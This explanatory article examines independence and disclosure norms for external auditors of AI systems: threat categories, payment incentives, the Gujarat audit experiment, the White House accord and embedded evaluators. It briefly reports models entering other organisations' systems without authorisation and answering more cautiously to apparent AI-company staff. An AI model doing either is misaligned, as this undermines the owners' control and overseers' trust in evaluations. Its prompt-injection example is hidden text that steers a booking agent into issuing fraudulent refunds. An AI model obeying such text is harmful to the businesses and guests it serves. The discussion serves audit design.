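# Independence and disclosure norms for external security auditors of AI systems

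## What security auditors of AI systems do and what makes them independent

An external security auditor of an AI system is a person or firm outside the company that builds or runs the system. The auditor attacks the system, tests its safeguards or examines how the company controls it, and then reports a judgement. "Auditor" here includes people who call themselves red-teamers, evaluators, assessors or certifiers, depending largely on the trade they came from. Independence norms are the rules and customs that limit an auditor's ties to the company under examination, and disclosure norms determine which of those ties the auditor must reveal to readers. Accountants have spent decades working out both, but in AI they are patchy. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains do.

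### One engagement, from contract to report

A hypothetical but ordinary case shows where auditors use judgement. A software company sells a customer-service agent, a language model with access to e-mail, booking records and a refund tool. A hotel chain wants to buy it but worries about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides hostile instructions in text that the agent reads. The attack works because the model receives its operator's rules and a guest's e-mail as one sequence of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from correspondence. For example, a guest could use white text on a white background to tell the agent to refund a booking to a new card, and the agent might do so. The hotel chain asks for evidence that this will not happen, and the software company hires a security firm to investigate.

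Much of an audit's outcome depends on the contract. In it, the two companies name the version of the agent to be tested and the channels that testers may attack, perhaps chat and e-mail but not attachments. They decide whether testers get only the chat window that a guest would see or also the agent's hidden instructions and logs. They also agree on what counts as a successful attack, such as a refund to an unauthorised card or the leak of another guest's address, and on who may read the report.

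The auditors then test the system, which differs from testing ordinary software because the same input can produce different outputs. One clean run therefore proves very little, and fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes this point about AI testing in general. Suppose a hostile e-mail has a one-in-fifty chance of getting the system to issue a refund, and each try is independent. A tester who sends it once will miss the flaw 98% of the time, and one who sends it ten times will still miss it 82% of the time. A criminal who sends 200 copies has about a 98% chance of at least one refund. Even after a hundred attempts without a success, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

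Suppose the testers write forty hostile e-mails and send each one a hundred times, and three of the forty produce refunds, each in between 1% and 6% of attempts. Whether the flaw is critical or moderate depends on how large a refund the agent can issue and whether a person checks it afterwards. The firm rates it critical in a draft report. The software company's engineers argue for "moderate", add a filter, and ask for a retest. After some discussion, the firm delivers a final report, and the software company passes a two-page summary to the hotel chain. The firm had discretion at every step, and could have used it to please its client without writing anything false.

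### Kinds of work

The hotel job is an example of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, choose their own methods and look for any way to make the system do harm. A penetration test of the same product would mostly target the servers, login page and database rather than the model. Flaws there tend to behave the same way each time, so engineers can patch one and show that it is gone. In a model evaluation, testers run the underlying model through a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule to produce a score that buyers can compare across models.

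In a controls audit, the auditor interviews staff, reads procedures and samples records to find out, for example, whether large refunds actually go to a person and whether anyone looked at the logs in March. In certification, the certifier also checks the company against a published standard and issues a certificate if the company meets its requirements.

Commercial products combine reviews of controls with technical testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, the organisation behind the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents. The offering pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, a well-established review of a service company's controls, and includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. This makes sense because a buyer cannot normally learn from a controls report how often hostile e-mails succeed,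 or from a red-team report whether anyone reads the logs.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In what it calls confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own tests by re-running them, judging whether they measure what they should, or examining the reasoning that leads from the results to the claim that the model is safe. In robustness work, which the Forum says includes adversarial testing, the assessor uses its own methods. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or labour that the developer lacks.

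The purpose of an assessment affects how much an outsider can conclude from it. If the software company had asked the security firm only to review its in-house injection tests, the purpose would have been confirmation. The Forum acknowledges that a review of test design cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the tests run, and that a review of the reasoning will not find new attack routes as a dedicated adversarial exercise can. Re-running the tests can also be difficult, since a developer may be unwilling to share the details needed to repeat them exactly. Supplementation calls for the most caution. The Forum describes it as less concerned with evaluating safety claims than with specialised test design and extra capacity. This makes the assessor's role close to that of temporary staff, so a company that later cites the work as outside approval is overstating it.

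Auditing has older terms for this difference. First-party work is a company's examination of its own product. In a keynote quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, described this as the standard practice in AI, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Second-party work is a customer's examination of a supplier, as when the hotel chain sends its own security staff. Third-party work is done by someone who is neither seller nor buyer. The security firm in the example would ordinarily be called a third party, even though the audited company usually pays it. But a contractor who joins the software company's own test team is still doing first-party work, so readers can infer little from the word "external" on a cover page.

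### The people on each side of a report

An audit involves an auditor, an audited company and a relying party. The auditor examines the audited company's system or security practice. The relying party acts on the report without having commissioned it. In the example this is the hotel chain, but it can also be an investor, a regulator or a member of the public. The relying party is in the weakest position of the three. The hotel chain did not set the scope, may see only the summary, and cannot easily repeat the tests. If the contract excluded attachments from testing, the hotel chain may never find out that an attack using one would have worked. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a wider endorsement of the system.

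Auditors come from several fields, each with its own practices and ties. One group is security vendors, which include penetration-testing firms that have moved into AI and newer companies that specialise in attacking language models. They know how attackers work, but some also sell defensive products, which gives them a financial interest in the results of their tests.

Accounting and certification firms such as Schellman know governance, controls and evidence. Desai, who runs Schellman, argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring something the other lacks, and that neither background alone qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. This view favors firms like hers, but the hotel case supports it, because the person who can write a hostile e-mail and the person who can tell whether a company's log reviews took place seldom have the same training.

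Non-profits do a good deal of the published research. One, Transluce, reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* says the effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. This matters for auditors who work inside a company, because a model may respond to them as it does to staff, with more cautious answers than it gives other users. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes how former OpenAI employees founded another organisation, AVERI, to set standards for audits.

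Government institutes are the remaining group. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for the science of AI evaluation, links the efforts of nine countries and the European Union, and regards third-party evaluators as crucial if businesses and governments are to trust advanced AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that in May 2026 the US government announced agreements to examine new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A government institute does not depend on a developer's fee, but it may have other interests. CGTN also cited American press accounts that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at finding software flaws. A government that hopes to use a model itself has an interest in the outcome of its assessment.

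### Independence in fact and in appearance

The most developed definitions of independence come from accountancy. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that the auditor reaches a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that the auditor avoids circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. This third party is hypothetical and need not be an accountant, but it knows enough to understand the matter and weighs every relevant fact that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know.

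An auditor can be independent in fact without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. If the lead tester in the hotel case owned shares in the software company but wrote a harsh report anyway, the tester would be independent in fact, but no sensible outsider would have counted on it. Another tester might have no shares and no history with the company, but quietly hope for a job there and rate a critical flaw as "moderate". That tester would appear independent without being so. Appearance matters because the hotel chain cannot inspect a tester's motives. It can only judge the ties it knows about, which is why the Code's imaginary judge has to be informed as well as reasonable. A shareholding therefore fails the test even if it has been kept secret.

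Independence is also distinct from competence. An auditor with no ties to anyone and no experience of prompt injection will honestly pass a vulnerable agent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants the audit team to have the same roles as the development team, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. IESBA's Code for accountants links independence and competence in one case. If a firm takes on work that its team lacks the skill to do, the Code treats this as a self-interest threat to competence. The fee gives the firm a reason to accept such work.

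Objectivity is wider than independence. IESBA defines it as judgement that is not compromised by bias, conflicts of interest, undue influence, or undue reliance on other people, organisations or technology. An auditor who has no connection with the software company can still lack objectivity, for example by letting a language model decide which of the 4,000 test e-mails succeeded and never checking its scores by hand. An employee of the software company can test its agent with complete objectivity and still not be independent. Certifiers tend to prefer the word impartiality, which overlaps heavily with objectivity but stresses even treatment, meaning that the same evidence should earn the same verdict for every client.

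*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports eight principles for AI audits from Brundage and his colleagues, with independence, rigour and access to information as separate items.

### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

IESBA sorts the circumstances that can undermine an accountant's judgement into five categories, which it calls threats. A threat is a reason for concern and does not prove that anyone's judgement was compromised.

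A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest might improperly influence the auditor. For example, a firm that wants next year's contract has an incentive to be lenient. A security vendor that tests an agent for prompt injection and also sells a filter against it has an incentive to overstate the problem, because alarming findings help sell the filter. This second incentive is less obvious, and relying parties usually worry about reports that are too lenient.

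A self-review threat arises when auditors must judge work that they or their colleagues did earlier. If the security firm wrote the agent's protective instructions and later tests them, each successful attack is evidence against its own work. Desai gives the more general example of an evaluator that helped design the controls under review. Building safeguards and breaking them take much the same skills, so a company that likes its consultants will be tempted to hire them for both.

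An advocacy threat arises when an auditor promotes a client's position so far that the auditor's objectivity suffers. For example, if the founder of a red-team firm tells buyers at a launch event that a client's agent is safe, the firm will find it hard to report six months later that the new version is unsafe.

The familiarity threat, in which a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic, has become a subject of dispute in AI. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside leading AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Chiodo objects, as Krywko reports it, that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go out for drinks with the staff on Fridays will soon be criticising friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University,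 called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files are as useless to them as none. These two demands conflict, because auditors learn most by talking to engineers every day, which also makes them more familiar with the staff.

An intimidation threat exists when actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. Desai imagines an evaluator who finds a serious vulnerability in a leading model, and a developer who disputes the finding or pushes to narrow its scope. Even an unwritten hint that the evaluator might lose access to the next model would be the same kind of pressure.

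One circumstance can create several threats at once. The firm that wrote the agent's safeguards probably hopes for more such work, so it faces a self-interest threat as well as a self-review threat. Under the Code, an accountant must identify and evaluate each threat, and address any that a reasonable and informed third party would find unacceptable. The accountant can remove the circumstance, for instance by selling the shares, or apply a safeguard, such as a review by a colleague who had no part in the work. The accountant can also decline the job, which is sometimes the only remedy. The Code binds professional accountants, so a red-teaming start-up with none on its staff is not required to follow it, though it can still use the five categories, and many such firms would benefit from doing so.

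### The White House accord

These distinctions became more urgent on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. Before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

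The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for unintended access to technical systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with the problems. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying the purpose was to give "the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended. Both groups are relying parties, and only the external auditor's judgement comes from outside the company.

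The accord created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It included no dates, but the companies set some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

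Under the December statement, each company is to set up its own team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". In the September accord, the company does the monitoring and the external auditor assesses whether it works. If the auditor is now to do some of the monitoring as well, it will be checking a control that it helps to run, which is a self-review threat. The December wording can also mean that only the internal team monitors, and Stan lists the commitments that way. The companies' contracts with their auditors will show which reading they chose, but outsiders may not get to see them.

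The larger gap, which Desai pointed out in November, is that the accord does not specify who may conduct the assessment, what independence requires or how the parties should handle conflicts of interest. Desai has a commercial interest here, since Schellman sells accredited audits and would gain from a rule that required them, but her reading of the text does not depend on that interest. She concludes that two developers could honour the same pledge with assessments of very different rigour, which is hard to dispute. Krywko, writing shortly before the signing, found no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, and the Frontier Model Forum has acknowledged that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. Six of the largest AI companies gave themselves four weeks to hire from that small pool. Any of them could meet the deadline by signing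 a contract with the firm that designed its safeguards, and the accord would not require the company to disclose this.

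## When the audited company pays the auditor

Each company that signed the White House accord will hire its own external auditor. Most auditing works this way, with the audited company choosing the auditor, paying it and deciding whether to rehire it the next year. Auditors may be reluctant to criticize a client who pays them, but payment cannot be the whole problem, since structural engineers and tax advisers regularly give paying clients bad news.

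### How repeat business can bend a report

The argument that client payment biases reports has several premises. The company can choose a different auditor next time, and it prefers a favourable report. The auditor wants more work, either from this company or from others that will hear how it behaved. The auditor can shade the report, meaning make it more favourable than the evidence supports, and expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. If any of these premises is false, the bias should shrink or disappear.

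A company that pays for an audit doesn't always want a favourable report. Suppose the software company in the hotel example hires testers privately, months before launch, to find holes that its engineers can fix. A tester who finds nothing looks like a waste of money and may lose the contract to one who finds more, so the temptation is to pad the report with trivial flaws. If the company instead needs a summary to show the hotel chain before the chain will sign, it benefits when the testers leave flaws out, and they are tempted to do so. A buyer should therefore ask what the company wanted the report for, as well as who paid for it.

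As for room to shade, the testers' discretion at every step of the hotel job offered plenty.

The last premise is a matter of arithmetic. Let V be the value of the future business that the auditor hopes to get from the client, and let p_f and p_a be the chances of getting it after a favourable and an adverse report. Let q be the chance that someone catches the auditor shading, and L the total loss if that happens, including lost clients and legal costs. Shading pays when

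(p_f − p_a) × V > q × L.

Suppose future business with a client is worth $600,000 to the auditor, and the client renews 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after an adverse one. Shading an adverse report into a favourable one then gains the auditor an average of $240,000 (40% of $600,000). If being caught would cost the auditor $2 million, shading is profitable as long as the chance of detection is below 12%.

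These figures are illustrative, and nobody outside the firms knows the real ones, but the formula shows when there is reason to worry. If a client's future business is worth $5 million and the renewal odds are the same, the expected gain from shading is $2 million, and shading is profitable unless detection is certain. This matters in AI because a few very large companies build the most advanced models, and an auditor that loses one of them cannot easily replace it.

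The loss also depends on how the auditor shades its findings. Inventing test results could end a firm, but calling a critical flaw moderate is a judgement the firm can defend in public, perhaps with some embarrassment. If the firm would lose only $500,000 when caught doing that, shading is profitable until the chance of detection reaches 48%.

An auditor who plays down a flaw is caught only if the flaw causes a visible incident, somebody compares the incident with the audit report, and that person shows that the auditor didn't simply miss the flaw. If the chances of these steps are 30%, 50% and 40%, the overall chance of detection is 6%, half the threshold in the first example. The last step is especially hard with language models, because honest testers often miss intermittent flaws and a dishonest one can claim to have done the same.

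### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence comes from outside AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

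The court had included safeguards that would look credible in an AI auditing standard. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit would cost roughly 40,000 for the textile plants that dominated the sample, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

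The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a system in which each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' pollutant readings at the same spots, typically within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew their readings might be checked. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

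Towards the end, the researchers ran back-checks at plants under the old system too. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors reported readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, at 73% of the plants, but the back-checks found readings in that range at only 19%. If plants had been aiming for the limit and just meeting it, both sets of readings would have clustered there. Only the auditors' readings did, so the researchers concluded that auditors were making them up.

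Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting continued, with auditors in the new system reporting 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported more violations where the plant did not choose or pay them. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. Higher pay does not fully explain it either. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

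About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. I would put more weight on the result about honesty than on the one about pollution.

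The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks as one package, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. They argue that the parts need one another, and the formula above helps to explain why. Random assignment removes the gain from shading a report, because the auditor's chance of future work no longer depends on the findings. Pooled pay without random assignment would leave plants free to shop for a lenient auditor. Back-checks raise the chance of detection, but an audit firm that depends on plants to rehire it would still profit from what Duflo and colleagues call "a reputation for leniency". Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

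The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This is consistent with the bonus having its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that year.

### What carries over to AI

Like most AI auditors, the Gujarat auditors were chosen and paid by the company they examined, which also received their reports. The experiment also gives reason to be wary of low prices, since a red-team engagement that costs less than the testers' time probably includes less testing than the report implies.

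Other parts of the setting have no counterpart in AI. Gujarat had numerical limits and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity or remove an audit firm from its register. No law sets a limit for prompt injection, and no regulator backs the accord. The Gujarat auditors also appear to have fabricated numbers, which is cruder than most of what an AI auditor would be tempted to do. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

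Credit ratings are a closer match in one respect, because a rating is a judgement rather than a meter reading. Duflo and her co-authors summarise work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the formula would predict. Duflo and her co-authors also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did.

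Auditors may not need to be dishonest for any of this to happen. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, a tester may sincerely come to see a flaw as moderate after a week of friendly calls with the client's engineers. The Gujarat results show that incentives can change what auditors report, but they provide little evidence about this kind of bias, since a firm that never took a reading knows that it did not. Sincere bias may well be the larger problem for AI auditors, because their work involves so many judgements of severity and scope. Threats of punishment would do less to prevent it, because people who do not notice their bias have no reason to fear being caught.

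Back-checks could work better for AI than one might expect. If the security firm keeps its forty hostile e-mails and the software company keeps the tested version of the agent, a second firm can send each e-mail another hundred times and compare the success rates. This would expose invented results and some careless scoring. The second firm also needs time to run its own attacks, because repeating the first firm's tests would miss any attack that firm chose not to try.

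### The case that reputation is enough

Defenders of the ordinary arrangement can accept the formula but dispute the numbers. An auditor sells little besides its credibility. Suppose the security firm has fifty clients whose future business is worth $30 million in total, and a scandal would drive away half of it. Getting caught would then cost the firm $15 million, so the $240,000 gain from pleasing one client is worth the risk only if the chance of detection is below 1.6%. On this view, a large firm with many small clients needs no special rules, and a company that wants people to believe its report will pay extra for an auditor known to be strict.

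This is a good argument when readers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones and can make companies care about the difference. For example, a hotel chain with a capable security team could refuse any report from an auditor whose past clients had suffered breaches, and the software company would have to hire a different one.

Auditors have reputations with clients as well as with readers of their reports, and the two can reward opposite behaviour. In Gujarat everyone knew that the audit reports were poor, but the market lasted for years because plants had to file reports and did not need anyone to believe them. The White House accord could create similar demand. A company can keep its pledge by hiring an auditor, and it gains nothing under the accord's terms by hiring a strict one. Customers, insurers or investors may still insist on a strict auditor, which would give auditors some reason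 to protect a reputation for rigour. Where they do not, a firm known for quick, painless audits could attract many clients.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic is the clearest public example of these problems, partly because it has been fairly open about them. On 18 September 2026, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as their developers intend (alignment). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic also said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet.

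Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. These are forecasts of spending on the field, not a fee from Anthropic to Accenture. Accenture will need years of evaluation contracts to earn its investment back, which makes future business more valuable to it. But much of that investment would be wasted if the public stopped believing its reports, so it also has more to lose if it is caught misreporting.

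The auditor's fee is probably a smaller problem than its other business ties to the company it audits. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's family of models (Anthropic 2025). Accenture sells services built on Claude and markets Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic. Stanciuc adds that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluator in this position has a reason to hope that Claude looks safe, even without pressure from Anthropic over future contracts, because a damaging report could put off Accenture's own customers.

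In the hotel example, suppose the security firm also resells the software company's agent and expects $10 million from doing so. If an adverse report lowers the chance of that income by only five percentage points, the firm's expected loss is $500,000, about twice what it would gain from better odds of renewing the audit. Paying for the audit from a pooled fund would not change that loss.

However, Accenture understands how large businesses use these models, partly through the same commercial work, and Anthropic gives this understanding as a reason for choosing it. Accenture also works with Anthropic's competitor. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the Anthropic deal. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but because it sells both companies' products,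 it still has an interest in customers thinking that advanced AI is safe to buy.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not be financially or operationally dependent on it. Whether Accenture meets this standard depends on what "dependent" means. If it means needing Anthropic's business to survive, Accenture passes, because a consulting firm of its size would survive the loss. Its case looks much weaker under the accountants' test of independence in appearance, since an informed outsider would at least want to see how Accenture separates its evaluators from the people who sell Claude.

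The same update contains a partial remedy. Anthropic has begun to give employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with another evaluator, SecureBio. If METR and Accenture examine the same safeguards and only METR finds them weak, Accenture will have to explain the difference. This works rather like a back-check, provided that their assignments overlap and both sets of findings become public.

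### Shares and donors

Money can also reach an auditor through its owners. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's direct competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Anthropic's own rule concerns evaluators that own shares in a developer, so it would not apply to a developer's investment in an evaluator.

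A rival's stake in an assessor might make it harsher, while the hope of more work from OpenAI might make it more lenient. Readers can't assume that the two influences cancel out, so they can't tell whether a mild report means that the model was safe or that one influence outweighed the other. The size of the stake and any control that comes with it also matter, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

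Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the standard bans financial control only by the company under evaluation, not by its competitors. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations. A similar rule for AI audits might let Goodfire's researchers run tests while somebody else writes the overall judgement.

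Non-profit evaluators have no shareholders, and some take no fees, but they still need money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members depend on charities whose billionaire donors also invest in AI companies, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of this money comes from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell and the donor was a charity called "Carboniferous Giving".

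*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies. METR responds that it takes no funding from the companies that build the most advanced models. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from these companies are well suited to judge what the models can do. Bak-Coleman anticipates the replies that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, but argues that the problem is the structure, not anyone's intentions.

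METR's answer deals with the most direct form of influence, because a developer cannot threaten to withhold a fee it does not pay. METR also seems able to do without such fees, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But refusing AI companies' money does not answer the charge, which concerns donors who own parts of those companies.

However, a donor's shares would bias a report only if the donor wanted a lenient one, noticed when it was not lenient, and gave less the next time. Bak-Coleman documents connections between people and institutions but presents no case of a donor doing this. Donors who support this work because they fear AI may well prefer alarming findings, which would push evaluators toward harsher reports. So the evidence of actual bias is weak, and its direction is uncertain. The charge is stronger as a complaint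 about appearances. An evaluator that gets most of its budget from one investor in AI should expect questions, and could answer many of them by publishing the percentage of its income that comes from each large donor.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Anthropic prefers pooled funding to direct payment. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the auditors. The lesson from Gujarat is that this achieves little if each developer still picks its own auditor, because an audit firm that wanted work would still have to please the developers.

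*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, goes further by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The government would directly oversee the auditing firms. Like the Gujarat experiment, the proposal combines assigned auditors with pooled pay, and the oversight could include back-checks if the clearinghouse chose to pay for them.

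The scheme's weak point is that membership is voluntary. A developer that dislikes its assigned auditor could leave, so the clearinghouse, which depends on fees, would have a reason to keep its members happy. The pressure would shift from the auditor to the body that accredits it. Congress could fix this by making membership compulsory. Large customers could achieve something similar by refusing reports from outside the scheme, though that would take a lot of coordination.

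Assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from, and conflicts of interest would shrink an already small pool for any given job. A random draw might send experts in biological risk to test a payment agent. A workable scheme would draw only from qualified firms without serious conflicts, which may leave only one firm for some jobs. Frequent reassignment also means losing auditors who have spent months learning a company's systems.

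The government could fund audits through taxes, so that developers would no longer pay their auditors. But auditors would then depend on officials, who may want to use a model themselves or avoid trouble with its developer. Garcia and Siegel Singh also worry about political influence. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is one reason they want accredited private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. The administration wants the industry to police itself and shows little interest in taking on the role.

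None of these schemes exists for AI, and other industries offer few working examples. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but the companies continued to pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

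In the meantime, a contract can reduce the auditor's incentive to shade its findings. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit-rating agencies that required payment up front, so that a client could not withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating. An AI company could also pay up front and commit to several years of audits that it cannot cancel because of the findings. If the software company did this, and only $150,000 of the $600,000 in future business still depended on its goodwill, the threshold at which shading stops being profitable would fall from 12% to 3%. Such a contract would help much less in an arrangement like Accenture's, where most of the business at stake probably lies outside the audit.

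## Free or discounted audits in exchange for publicity

Some security firms test a company's AI system for free, or well below their usual price, and expect to earn the money back by publicizing the work. They give up the protection of a fee collected up front, which stays the same whatever the auditor finds.

In *Free AI Security Testing* (2025), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a founder using the name aiagentlover offered free red-teaming to five to ten companies. The founder and a partner had built a red-teaming platform and wanted to try it out before looking for investors. Each company would get a full report with steps to reproduce the attacks, as well as advice on fixes and a second test. In return, the founders wanted access to the company's system and permission to use the anonymised results as a case study. One reader replied that this was too much to ask from an account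 created 19 minutes earlier, and wanted to see some code first.

That reply shows why people make such offers. A new auditor needs a track record to get clients but can only build one by working for clients, and free work is one of the few ways to get started.

### What each side gives

Suppose the security firm in the hotel example normally charges $40,000 for a test like the one it ran on the booking agent, but this time charges the software company nothing. The firm still does the same work, including the retest. The software company can give the firm something in return in several ways, some of which depend much more on the test result than others.

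The least a software company can offer in publicity is its logo on the audit firm's client page. The logo shows only that the two companies did business, not how the agent performed, so the software company can allow it even after a bad report. A testimonial is praise from a named person, such as the head of security. Case-study rights let the audit firm describe the system, the attacks and what the testers found. These rights are usually the most valuable to the firm because future clients can see how it works, but they are also what a client with an embarrassing flaw will most want to withhold. In a joint announcement, both companies publicise the audit together, perhaps on the day the agent goes on sale, when few companies would want to disclose a critical flaw.

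The software company will reasonably want to approve whatever the audit firm publishes, since a case study could reveal trade secrets or a flaw its engineers haven't fixed. But if it can refuse the text without giving a reason, it can also suppress an accurate account it finds embarrassing.

The contract should also cover what happens after a bad result. Otherwise, the two companies will negotiate once the draft report is ready, when the audit firm has already done the work and has little left to bargain with. The software company might allow a positive story about a flaw that the testers found and the engineers fixed. It might instead insist on anonymity, delay the case study until interest has faded, or refuse to allow one.

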